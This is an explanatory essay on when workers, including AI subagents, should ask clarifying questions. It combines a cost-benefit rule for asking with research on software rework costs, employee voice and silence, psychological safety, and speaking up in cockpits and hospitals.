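Boehm himself qualified the claim, and had already published a flatter curve for small projects in 1980. In their 2001 list, Boehm and Basili said that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Even in large critical systems, they wrote, a good architecture can greatly reduce the increase by confining most fixes to small parts of the code.

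In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that problems cost more to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation they found led back to Boehm's book or his related work. A 2004 NASA paper listed nine sources for the rising cost, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

They then examined 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time and record each defect, along with the stage at which it entered and the stage at which they removed it. The researchers divided the time a team spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed there. For defects that entered at the requirements stage, they found these times:

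| Stage at which the team removed the defect | Median minutes per defect | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test (one component alone) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (components together) | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The largest increase in this table is only about threefold, and none of the differences between stages was statistically significant. Among all the defects they studied, the researchers found one significant rise, which was for mistakes from the planning stage. These took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in a unit test.

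The researchers acknowledge most of the limits of their data. Teams that choose such a disciplined method may be unusually good at containing mistakes, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six or seven people. The study treated severe and trivial defects alike, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Its records also stop at delivery, so they can't be used to test the claim that a fix after delivery costs 100 times more. The defect logs might leave out the worst misunderstandings. If a firm builds the wrong screen and the hospital asks for a different one, the team might record a new requirement instead of a defect.

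In small, well-run projects, a typical mistake doesn't get dramatically more expensive to fix before release. Steep increases remain plausible for large or safety-critical systems, and for early decisions that everything else depends on. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose basic design may be too expensive to change late even if the software for its radar displays isn't. People from Toshiba and IBM reported at industry workshops that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery, but nobody published the raw data. A worker deciding whether to ask should therefore estimate the rework for the task at hand instead of assuming a standard multiplier.

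### When to ask

Let $p$ be the chance that the worker has misread the task, and $R$ the cost of redoing the work in that case. A worker who goes ahead without asking can expect to lose $pR$ on average. Asking costs $c$, and with chance $r$ the reply settles the matter. The expected loss from rework then falls to $(1-r)pR$, a saving of $rpR$. The worker should ask when

$$r \times p \times R > c$$

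Suppose asking a clarifying question takes 1 hour, including the time of the person who answers, the reply settles the matter 80% of the time, and rework after a misreading would take 10 hours. If the chance of a misreading is 30%, asking saves 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4 hours of rework on average, so the worker should ask. If the chance is 10%, asking saves only 0.8 hours, and the worker should state the assumption and proceed. The two options break even at 12.5%.

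The dispute over late fixes is about $R$, the time a late fix takes. If a misreading that would take an hour to correct at once takes 100 hours after delivery, then with the same $r$ and $c$, a worker should ask about anything with more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong. At the 5-to-1 ratio for small systems, $R$ is 5 hours and the threshold is 25%. If the late fix takes half an hour, roughly what Menzies and colleagues measured at integration testing, a question that takes an hour always uses more time than it saves, even if the worker has certainly misread the task.

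So far, the alternative to asking has been to go ahead and say nothing. If the worker could instead state the assumption and go ahead, with almost no extra effort, let $q$ be the chance that the requester objects in time. The worker should then ask only when $(r-q) \times p \times R > c$. At a 30% chance of a misreading, a 50% chance of a timely objection cuts the extra saving from asking to 0.9 hours, which is less than the hour that asking takes. A worker whose requester reads progress notes can therefore ask less often than one whose notes go unread.

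The reply may also settle nothing because the requester doesn't know the answer yet. If a question to the hospital would help only 20% of the time, it saves an average of 0.6 hours at $p = 0.3$ and isn't worth asking. A prototype that takes two hours but settles the matter 80% of the time is worth building because it saves 2.4 hours on average.

The hardest quantity to estimate is $p$, because people tend to trust their own work. Boehm and Basili cite a 1987 study in which 44% of 27 spreadsheets by experienced developers contained nontrivial errors, although the developers were confident in them. A worker who is unaware of a hidden requirement will put the chance of a mistake near zero. If three of the last ten tasks from the same committee came back for changes because of a misunderstanding, 30% is a better starting estimate than the worker's intuition about the next task.

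Asking a question between subcalls can take very little time. If a question took 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, and rework still took 10 hours, a worker should ask whenever the chance of a misreading was above 1 in 800. But subcalls are often quick to redo as well, and the rule depends on the ratio of the two times. A child that can't wait for a reply has to return its question instead of an answer, and the parent then has to send the request again. The parent would also have to resend the request if it spotted a wrong answer, so in that case the question saves nothing. Asking is worthwhile when the parent wouldn't notice the mistake and would go on to use the answer, because $R$ then includes redoing everything built on it.

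For a short subtask such as the price request, it is often better for the child to return all three prices than to ask, since this takes a few more seconds and saves the parent a second call. When the work is too long to do three times, the child should return the question before starting.

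## Why employees speak up or stay silent

The rule for when to ask compares the time a question takes with the rework it could save. An employee who doubts an assignment also has to consider that the rework often falls on someone else, while any embarrassment falls on her. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) describes a product development team at an office furniture maker. One member thought the team's assignment plainly served the company's internal needs and not its customers. Many colleagues wanted to do it anyway, and the member thought they were "worried about getting their hands slapped." A senior manager later complained that the team had gone too far before checking enough with customers. Another team at the same company talked to more than a hundred customers and adjusted its goal as a result.

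### Exit, voice and silence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave researchers their basic vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers or members who dislike what an organization is doing can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. But few employees would resign over one odd request, and Hirschman wrote less about people who stay and keep their doubts to themselves.

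*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) reviews research on why employees speak up or stay silent. It defines voice as informal, voluntary communication of ideas, concerns or problems to someone higher up who could act on them, with the aim of improving something. Silence is withholding such input. Suppose a pharmacist gives a committee a list of side effects in adults when the list is meant for a children's ward. If she noticed the problem but only grumbled about it to a colleague over lunch, she didn't use her voice in this sense. If she never noticed it, she wasn't silent either, since she had nothing to withhold. The committee receives the same list in both cases, but encouraging her to speak up would help only in the first, and telling her the list's purpose would help only in the second.

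Morrison (2023) returned to the subject in *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, reviewing 158 newer papers. Many of them separate promotive voice, which offers a suggestion ("Shall I list the side effects in children instead?"), from prohibitive voice, which points out a problem ("This list won't help you"). Pointing out problems tends to make speakers more anxious, while offering suggestions tends to make them proud. A worker can often rephrase an objection as a suggestion, but only if she knows enough to propose a better task.

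### Safety and impact

Researchers had largely agreed by 2014 that an employee with a doubt makes two judgments, about whether speaking up is safe and whether it will change anything. Both fit into the earlier rule, under which a worker should ask when the rework a question can be expected to save, $r \times p \times R$, exceeds the cost of asking, $c$. An employee's sense of her own impact is roughly her estimate of $r$, the chance that the reply settles the matter. Fear adds a personal cost, $s$, so she speaks up when

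$$r \times p \times R > c + s$$

In the earlier example, a question that takes 1 hour saves 2.4 hours of rework on average. If the pharmacist thinks there is only a 20% chance that the chair would act on her question, the average saving falls to 0.6 hours, and she keeps quiet however friendly the chair is. If she thinks the chance is 80%, the saving is 2.4 hours, but she still keeps quiet if she would give up 2 hours of her own time to avoid looking foolish, because asking is then as bad for her as losing 3 hours. She has even less reason to ask if other people would do the rework and she values their time less than her own.

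Morrison argues that this picture of a calculating employee is incomplete. Fear can stop people before they weigh whether to speak, and some hold fixed beliefs about the danger of speaking up that have little to do with their current manager. Others speak up partly because they want their boss to notice them, which would make $s$ negative in the formula.

### Why more voice may not mean less silence

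An employee either raises or withholds any single doubt, but one who speaks up more often over a month may also stay silent more often. Suppose one pharmacist has ten doubts in a month and raises five, while a colleague has two and raises one. The first pharmacist speaks up five times as often as the colleague and also withholds five times as many doubts.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 162 papers, with over 50,000 respondents for voice and about 12,500 for silence. The correlation between the two was −.15 after the usual statistical corrections, so how often someone speaks up accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how often they hold back.

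Sherf and colleagues explain this with a theory from personality research, in which one mental system drives people toward rewards and another steers them away from threats. Employees speak up to achieve something, so speaking up should depend mainly on whether they expect to make a difference. They stay silent to avoid harm, so silence should depend mainly on how safe they feel. The data fit this prediction. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in speaking up that their model could explain, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% of the explained variation and impact for 11%. In both cases, the model may explain a modest part of the total variation.

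A later survey, repeated over six months, found the same pattern both between employees and from month to month. Voice and silence in one month didn't predict how safe or influential people felt later, which counts against the idea that people feel safe because they have already spoken up. Other causes are still possible. For example, a new manager who is both friendly and quick to act could raise safety and impact together, and a survey of employees might not cover the manager.

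The simple formula can't produce this pattern, because a rise in $r$ and a fall in $s$ both turn some withheld doubts into spoken ones, so whatever raises voice must lower silence equally. Feeling influential may lead people to look for problems, which gives them more to say without making the frightening doubts any easier to raise. This would also explain a finding Morrison reports, that employees with more access to suggestion boxes and other formal channels used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about withholding anything that might upset the group.

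In a 33-country study in the same review, employees in places where people accept large differences in rank reported more silence out of resignation and to protect others, but no more out of fear. Resignation sounds like a judgment that speaking up would have little effect, so safety can't be the whole explanation for silence.

This suggests that staff need to hear the committee chair say "don't be afraid to ask" and also see the chair rewrite a request because somebody questioned it.

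### Psychological safety in 51 teams

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson distinguishes it from closeness, because members of a close-knit group may be especially reluctant to disagree. In her earlier study of hospital teams, psychological safety differed between teams in the same hospital. One nurse said that because the drugs were toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!"

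At the furniture company, 427 members of 51 teams filled in her survey. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team," as well as their team's learning behavior, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Outside managers who received each team's work separately rated its learning and performance.

Safety and learning behavior correlated at .80 when team members rated both, but at .60 when outside managers rated the learning. These correspond to about 64% and 36% of the variation between teams. The gap may arise partly because outsiders miss what goes on inside a team, and partly because people who are happy with their team rate it highly on everything. Many studies of voice have only employees' own answers, so they can't separate these two effects.

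Safety also correlated at .47 with the managers' ratings of performance. When Edmondson included both safety and learning behavior in one statistical model, learning behavior still predicted performance, but safety no longer had a statistically significant effect. This suggests that safety improves a team's work mainly because people on safe teams ask questions and discuss mistakes.

Edmondson had also expected people to admit errors more readily if they believed their team could use the information, a belief close to perceived impact. Confidence in the team helped predict learning beyond what safety predicted when outsiders rated the learning, but not when members rated their own. The study covered one company at one time, so it can't show whether safety led to learning or learning led to safety.

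### What later research adds

A 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples totaling more than 22,000 people. Psychological safety correlated at .62 with learning behavior, .52 with information sharing, .43 with task performance and only .13 with creative performance. These figures come from *Psychological safety*, a 2023 evidence review by Capezio, Barends and colleagues for the British professional body for human resources staff.

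The evidence on speaking up is less consistent. Capezio and colleagues list voice and silence among the outcomes strongly linked to safety, meaning a correlation above .5, but the correlations in their table range from .19 to .60. The .24 figure comes from a meta-analysis of voice by Chamberlin and colleagues. It is about what one would expect if voice depends mainly on impact, as Sherf and colleagues argue.

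Most of this research provides weak evidence about cause and effect. Of the 89 studies that Capezio and colleagues included, most surveyed people only once, and only eight earned one of the top grades for trustworthiness. The reviewers warn that a supportive workplace or a cohesive team may cause psychological safety rather than result from it.

*See something, say something*, by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, pooled 49 studies with 50,856 participants on safety voice (speaking up about hazards at work). Workers spoke up more where leaders and coworkers supported safety, and those who spoke up also followed safety rules more closely. A hazard such as a loose railing is easier to report than a bad assignment, because the person who wrote the assignment might take offense. In an emergency, a worker may have only seconds to contradict a superior.

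Experiments can test whether a manager's behavior causes people to feel safer. In the fall of 2021, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*) ran an experiment that randomly assigned about 1,000 teams at the drug maker Sandoz/Novartis to three groups. In one group, managers received emails encouraging weekly one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee, such as career plans. In the second, managers received the same encouragement, with advice to use the meetings to remove obstacles such as competing goals and unnecessary projects. Managers in the control group were told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

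After six weeks, employees rated two statements from 0 to 100, about whether they felt safe sharing feedback and whether the team valued different perspectives. The average before the experiment was about 83. The table shows how many more points teams gained than the control group, overall and for teams that started in the lowest, middle and highest third.

| Topic of the meetings | All teams | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
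|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's needs | +1.8 | +4.4 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Obstacles to the work | +0.8 | +0.4 | +3.0 | −1.2 |

The gains for the first kind of meeting were statistically significant overall and in the lower two thirds, but for the second kind, only the gain in the middle third was significant. The overall gain of 1.8 points is small, at 16% of a standard deviation, though sending a few emails takes little effort. Managers could ignore the emails, so the averages may understate the effect of the meetings themselves.

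The meetings about obstacles are closer to the hospital's problem, because they invited employees to say what was wrong with their work. They barely helped the teams that felt least safe. The estimates are rough, with only 156 to 190 teams in each third, but people who don't trust their manager plausibly won't name a pointless project when the manager asks them to.

Neither kind of meeting changed how employees rated a statement about the whole company, "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences." The trial also measured feelings, not whether anyone raised more concerns. In a version revised in May 2025, Castro and colleagues report on over 500 teams with more than 4,300 employees and reach much the same conclusion. They add that the meetings worked especially well for junior leaders and for mostly male teams.

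### Doubts about the assignment itself

Most research on voice is about problems and ideas in general. Research on badly specified work is mostly about how it affects people, not whether they speak up about it.

Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about what others expect of an employee. Robert Kahn and his colleagues made it a standard topic in *Organizational Stress* (1964), and researchers usually measure it by asking employees whether they know their responsibilities and how much authority they have. A 2000 meta-analysis by Travis Tubré and Judith Collins found a correlation of about −.2 between role ambiguity and job performance. Role ambiguity concerns the whole job, so a pharmacist whose job is perfectly clear can still receive an underspecified subtask like the price request. But role ambiguity probably makes that request harder to question. If she doesn't know whether her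 job includes choosing how to compare prices, she can't tell whether the chair would welcome the question or wonder why she hadn't decided for herself.

The pharmacist could also find out without asking. Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings pointed out in 1983 that employees get feedback by watching what happens around them and drawing conclusions (monitoring) as well as by asking (inquiry). She could look up the committee's last report and see that it used prices per course. This spares her the embarrassment of asking, but it can mislead her, because this time the committee may care about the blood test.

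The closest concept to a task that seems misguided is the illegitimate task, which Norbert Semmer and his colleagues at the University of Bern describe as one that an employee feels nobody should have asked them to do. It may be unreasonable, as when a pharmacist has to repair the printer, or unnecessary, as when she has to type in data that another department already holds. Researchers have linked such tasks to stress and resentment. However, how people feel about a task is a poor guide to whether it is ill-posed. An employee can feel that a task is unnecessary only because nobody explained it, and a misguided task can seem sensible. Most pharmacists, for example, would see the side-effects request as ordinary work.

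When an employee does see the problem, unspoken beliefs may keep her from mentioning it. James Detert and Amy Edmondson called these "implicit voice theories" in a 2011 paper based on interviews and surveys. They identified five:

- The boss feels ownership of the present arrangement and will take criticism personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
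- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

All five beliefs apply to the hospital's requests. The chair wrote the requests, so any objection is about the chair's own work. If the pharmacist believes she needs a solution before speaking up, she may not mention the adult list until she has found the data on children, and may never mention it if she can't find any. Taking the matter to the chief pharmacist would mean going over the chair's head. At a committee meeting, even a polite "there was no placebo group" corrects the chair in public. Because people bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, and perhaps from childhood, a new chair who welcomes questions may have to show this several times before anyone asks one.

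### Whether asking makes a person look incompetent

Edmondson cites earlier research in which people avoided asking for help, even when it would have benefited their organization, because they feared looking incompetent and losing promotions or good assignments. In their 2015 paper *Smart People Ask (for) Advice*, Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer tested whether this fear is justified. In one experiment, participants finished a task and then received a message from a supposed partner who was about to start it. Some messages asked for advice and others just wished the participant well. Participants rated the partner as more competent when the message asked for advice. Across the experiments, asking improved competence ratings most when the task was difficult and when the person asked was the one giving the rating, and it did not improve them when the task was easy.

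These results should be given less weight until other researchers have replicated them. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In another experiment from 2015, by Ashleigh Shelby Rosette and colleagues, participants rated male leaders who asked for help as less competent than those who didn't, but they didn't rate female leaders lower for asking.

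Asking for advice flatters the other person's expertise, but a clarifying question implies that their request was unclear. It may still make a good impression. When a committee chair asks a pharmacist which drug is cheaper, "Do you want the price per dose, per course or per patient?" shows she saw that the answer depends on the measure. "What do you mean by cheaper?" shows much less, and the chair might think she is asking about an easy task. Someone worried about looking foolish can therefore do some of the work before asking, for example by giving all three prices and asking which one the committee will use.

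Morrison reports that supervisors gave higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees spoke up more often. A junior pharmacist might therefore get little credit for a good question but still face all the consequences of a bad one.

### What remains for a subcall to weigh

A stateless subcall has no career to protect, so $s$ should be zero, unless the model has learned reticence from human writing. Whether speaking up has any effect still depends on the parent. Suppose a child returns the list of side effects in adults with a warning that it may not apply to children. A parent that reads the warning can send a new request. If the parent is a program that copies each reply into a table, the warning may end up in a cell that nobody reads. A parent that has used up its budget of calls may read the warning but be unable to send another request.

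A child's flags can be worth writing even if the parent ignores most of them. If a flag takes 36 seconds to write, the chance of a misreading is 30% and the rework would take 10 hours, the flag is worth writing as long as the parent acts on more than one in 300. If the parent never acts on flags, writing one achieves nothing, however little time it takes.

People who get no response to their suggestions tend to stop making them. A child agent that keeps no memory between tasks won't stop for this reason, because it has no record of its earlier warnings being ignored. It also can't learn that its warnings go unread, or that different wording would have got a response.

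## Challenging a superior in cockpits and operating rooms

A first officer, the second in command of an airliner, or a trainee in an operating room may have only minutes to change a superior's mind, whereas a pharmacist can ask again next week if a committee chair ignores her question. Cockpits also provide unusually good evidence about these exchanges because voice recorders preserve the junior's words and the senior's reply, while most research on speaking up relies on what people remember.

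The authority gradient, a term that Elwyn Edwards applied to cockpits in the 1970s, can cause trouble when it is too steep or too shallow. With a steep gradient, a first officer may let a captain's mistake stand. With almost no gradient, two pilots may argue about who decides while the aircraft keeps descending. Most of the research concerns steep gradients.

### An hour over Portland

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 approached Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board. As the landing gear went down, the crew heard a loud thump and the aircraft swung to the right. The lights that should have shown that the main gear was down stayed dark because corrosion had let the right gear fall freely, and the fall had disabled a switch. The captain circled at 5,000 feet to deal with the problem. The aircraft had about 13,300 pounds of fuel, enough for an hour at the 220 pounds a minute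 it was burning. An hour later it ran out of fuel and crashed six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the landing gear malfunction. The flight engineer had checked the indicators on the wings and found the main gear locked down, in which case the flight manual let the captain land at his discretion. But the captain wanted the cabin ready for an evacuation first. The manual told him to give the head flight attendant a time limit, but he didn't, assuming she would need 10 or 15 minutes. The investigators thought she probably got the impression that thoroughness mattered more than speed. Her subtask was underspecified, and she didn't ask how long she had.

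Meanwhile the other two men in the cockpit kept mentioning the fuel. AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report, gives the times.

| Time | Remark about fuel | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|
| 17:48 | The first officer asked him what the fuel showed. | He answered "Five," meaning 5,000 pounds. |
| 17:50 | Flight engineer: "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." | A minute later he had the engineer tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. |
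| 17:56 | The first officer asked the engineer how much was left. The answer was 4,000 pounds. | He sent the engineer to see how the cabin was getting on. |
| 18:02 | Flight engineer: "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." | He said "Okay" and explained what to do if the gear collapsed on landing. |
| 18:06 | First officer: "We're going to lose an engine." | He asked, "Why?" |

The 3,000 pounds of fuel reported at 18:02 would last less than 14 minutes at 220 pounds a minute. Neither the engineer nor anyone else did that calculation aloud. At 18:02 the aircraft was five nautical miles from the airport and flying away from it. When the captain asked for clearance to land, at 18:07, it was 19 miles away.

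The engineer's remark at 17:50 is the closest thing to an objection. The captain had asked for the landing weight, assuming they would fly another fifteen minutes and land with three or four thousand pounds of fuel. The engineer said that wasn't enough, then worked out the weight using 3,000 pounds. The company heard the captain's more optimistic estimate but not the engineer's objection.

The investigators' conclusions are not entirely consistent. They found that neither junior conveyed any concern about running out of fuel until the accident was inevitable, yet they said the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond properly to his crew's "advisories" about it. The engineer's "Not enough" sounds like concern by any ordinary standard, although he dropped the point within seconds. The investigators also noted that apparently nobody had the specific job of watching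 the fuel while the others worked on the gear. Each crew member may have assumed that somebody else had worked out how long the fuel would last.

### Hints, commands and scripts

Linguists call the softening of a request mitigation, and writers on aviation call the result mitigated speech. In the late 1990s, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu gave pilots descriptions of risky situations and asked what they would say to the other pilot. Captains mostly chose commands, while first officers mostly chose hints. The researchers sorted the wordings into six kinds, which the following invented lines apply to Flight 173, from most to least direct:

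- Command: "Turn toward the airport now."
- Shared obligation: "We need to start the approach now."
- Suggestion: "Let's go in."
- Question: "When do you want to start the approach?"
- Preference: "I think it would be wise to land soon."
- Hint: "We're getting down on fuel."

Before the first engine failed, the crew spoke about fuel only in questions and hints, apart from the engineer's remark at 17:50, and even that left the captain to draw the conclusion. The first officer of Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed into the Potomac River in January 1982, also raised his concern as a question. In AVweb's *CVR Transcript for the Crash of Air Florida Flight 90*, he reacts to the aircraft's performance on the takeoff run with "That don't seem right, does it?" That wording invites reassurance, and the captain dismissed his concern. The crash killed 78 people.

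The power gradient between pilots seems to have more effect than gender or culture on whether they speak up, according to Psych Safety's research summary *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*.

A junior may soften a remark for a practical reason rather than out of timidity, since a bare command can make a captain defend his authority instead of checking the gauge. When Fischer and Orasanu asked pilots which wordings would work best, both captains and first officers favored ones that explained the problem and treated it as one the whole crew shared. "We have thirteen minutes of fuel left, so we need to start the approach" does both, and it is as polite as anything the crew actually said.

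Trainers have turned this into scripts that become more direct if the superior doesn't respond. PACE, which the former airline pilot Robert Besco published in the 1990s, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. On Flight 173, the engineer might have begun with "Do you know we're down to 5,000 pounds?" then continued with "If we hold for another fifteen minutes, we won't have enough for a second attempt." The third step would have been "You have to start the approach now," and the fourth would have been for the first officer to turn the aircraft. A shorter script for hospitals, CUS, has three steps: "I'm concerned," "I'm uncomfortable," and "This is a safety issue."

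The two-challenge rule limits how long a junior should keep raising a concern before taking stronger action. In aviation, a pilot who fails to respond properly to two challenges counts as incapacitated, and the other pilot takes over. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach, and about a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer didn't take control. TeamSTEPPS, a US program that trains hospital teams, has a gentler version, in which a nurse or trainee who gets no proper answer after raising a concern twice takes stronger action or goes to someone with more authority. Some workplaces also give staff a formal right to halt the work.

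These scripts make speaking up less personal, because a junior who issues a second challenge is following a procedure that the senior has also learned. But the junior still has to decide whether the senior has answered. When the captain was told that 3,000 pounds of fuel remained, he replied "Okay" without saying when he would land, which was what the crew needed to know. The scripts also don't help a junior who hasn't noticed the danger.

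### How often juniors stay silent

In *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), 1,751 pilots and cabin crew described occasions when they had thought they should speak up. They had stayed silent on half of those occasions, despite decades of crew training. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, stayed silent most often. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressure such as keeping to a schedule. People may misremember such episodes, though, and the ones they recall probably include many small matters.

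Simulations let researchers observe whether people speak up, without relying on participants' memories. In an experiment published by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues in 2014, 55 medical students assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged a randomly chosen half to ask questions, discouraged the others, and later made a scripted mistake. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) of the discouraged students. Both groups had the same training and saw the same mistake, so the surgeon's manner explains the gap. However, the patient was a model, and the students probably didn't expect to work with that surgeon again.

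### What 172 recordings show about listening

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, examined 172 transcripts of accidents between 1962 and 2018, mostly from cockpit voice recorders. The data contained 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Research assistants marked each turn in which somebody raised a hazard and checked the next three turns for a response. A response scored −1 if the others disagreed, 0 if they ignored the remark, 1 if they accepted it in words and 2 if they acted at once.

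Crews raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and on average they did so in 14% of their turns. The responses averaged 0.89, so crews usually at least acknowledged a concern. All the responses were favorable in 82 accidents, but crews listened poorly more than once in 33 others, and 33 times in one of them. Captains' concerns got better responses than their juniors' did. Crews who listened poorly also tended to raise fewer hazards, though listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

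The researchers conclude that speaking up isn't enough and that training should do more to make people listen. In one of their examples, the flight engineer of Kalitta Flight 808 warned twice about the low airspeed before the plane stalled, while the captain was trying to find a strobe light on the ground. In another, a copilot on Aeroflot Flight 9981 called for the crew to abandon the landing, but the captain asked why, and by the time he agreed it was too late. The recordings also include crews who listened well but couldn't avoid crashing. The pilots of SAS Flight 751 knew that their engines were failing, but the cause was ice that had already broken off the wings and entered them.

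The near-universal speaking up looks less surprising given that the study counted a crew as speaking up if anyone in the cockpit mentioned a hazard even once. Noort and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier estimate that people raise about 44% of their concerns, but the two figures measure different things. If a crew has eight separate concerns and raises each with a 44% chance, it will raise at least one about 99% of the time. Crews could therefore withhold half their concerns, as in Bienefeld and Grote's survey, and still speak up in almost every accident.

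The coding also didn't measure how direct a remark was. "Lot of birds here" counted as a concern, and so would a question that hinted at low fuel. One of the study's examples of a concern that led to immediate action comes from the last two minutes of Flight 173, when the first officer said "We can't make anything" and the captain told him to declare an emergency.

A larger problem is that every flight in the study crashed or had a serious accident. Suppose 1,000 flights run into trouble, and the crew raises the danger on 990 and stays silent on 10. If all 10 silent flights crash and only a tenth of the others do, 99 of the 109 crashes (91%) will include a warning. Someone who read only the crash transcripts would think warnings barely helped, although in this example they cut the risk of a crash from 100% to 10%. Noort and colleagues acknowledge that they had no normal flights or close calls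 for comparison, because airlines guard those recordings.

*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) studied 45 transcripts and found that crews who engaged with a concern could build a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), analyzed 412 incidents and found that listening helped teams regain their grasp of the situation, which was associated with less severe outcomes. Incidents vary in how badly they end, so they are better than accidents alone for studying how listening relates to outcomes, although crews in milder emergencies may simply have more time to listen.

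### Two improper telephone orders

In two hospital experiments, a superior gave nurses an order they should have refused. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses on duty and tell them to give a patient a drug. According to JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, the drug wasn't on the approved list and the dose exceeded the safe daily maximum. The drug was a harmless placebo. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before the researchers stopped them. When the researchers asked other nurses what they would do in that situation, most said they would refuse.

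The nurses who complied in the Hofling experiment, which is often presented as a study of obedience, did not all face the same choice. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of them had noticed that the dose was too high and went ahead anyway, while the rest had not noticed. Encouraging nurses to speak up could have helped only those who had a doubt and kept it to themselves, since the others needed a reason to read the label again.

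In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported a similar experiment with a different result. The order was for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it. According to Simply Psychology, Rank and Jacobson thought the nurses could defy the doctor more easily because they knew what an overdose would do. They could justify a refusal by pointing to the harm to the patient instead of a rule about telephone orders.

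The drop from 95% to 11% is far too large to be chance, even with so few nurses, so obedience to a doctor's voice isn't a fixed trait of nurses. But the cause of the drop is unclear, because the drug and the chance to consult changed together. The studies also took place in different hospitals eleven years apart, and nurses' training and their standing with doctors may have changed in that time. To separate the effects of the drug and the chance to consult, researchers would need four groups of nurses, one for each combination of a familiar or unfamiliar drug and colleagues nearby or not.

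Both causes are plausible. A familiar drug makes the mistake easier to see and the objection easier to explain. A colleague can confirm that the dose is wrong and share the blame for refusing. Whom nurses hold responsible also seems to matter. In a 1995 study that JoVE cites, Sharon Krackow and Thomas Blass asked nurses about times when a doctor had given them an inappropriate order. Those who had obeyed put more of the responsibility on the doctor, and those who had refused put more of it on themselves. But people may assign responsibility this way afterward to excuse what they did.

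### Whether training changes behavior and outcomes

After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to have airlines train captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness. NASA researchers had already begun work on the problem. These efforts led to cockpit resource management, later renamed crew resource management (CRM), in which crews practice dividing tasks, asking for information and questioning one another. United was among the first airlines to adopt it. Advocates often cite another United flight, a DC-10 that lost its hydraulic systems over Iowa in 1989. Its crew and an off-duty captain traveling as a passenger worked together to reach the runway at Sioux City, and almost 200 people survived. The crew might have cooperated just as well without the training, however.

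Noort and colleagues compared accidents before and after about 1981, when the first training programs appeared. In the later accidents, crews listened better but raised hazards less often. The researchers suggest that crews may have spoken up less because captains who listened the first time didn't need to be told again, or because the training prevented the accidents that would have shown its benefits. Other things changed over the same decades; for example, most cockpits lost their flight engineer. Airlines also adopted the training at different times, so 1981 is only a rough dividing line.

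The improvement in listening was largely confined to airlines from countries with low power distance, where people expect less deference to rank. Juniors also spoke up more in those countries. The odds of a junior raising a hazard were lower by a factor of about 1.5 in countries that scored 50 points higher on a power-distance index running from about 0 to 100. The researchers used the airline's country for every pilot because they couldn't find out individual nationalities.

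Experiments on training hospital staff to speak up have had mixed results. In a 2009 study, May Pian-Smith and colleagues put anesthesia trainees through a simulated case, taught them the two-challenge rule and then gave them a second case. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly the second time. But the study had no untrained group, and people who have just had a lesson on challenging superiors will be looking for a chance to do it. In a randomized trial of practicing anesthesiologists, reported in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues found that those who had attended a workshop on speaking up did no better in a simulated operation than those who hadn't.

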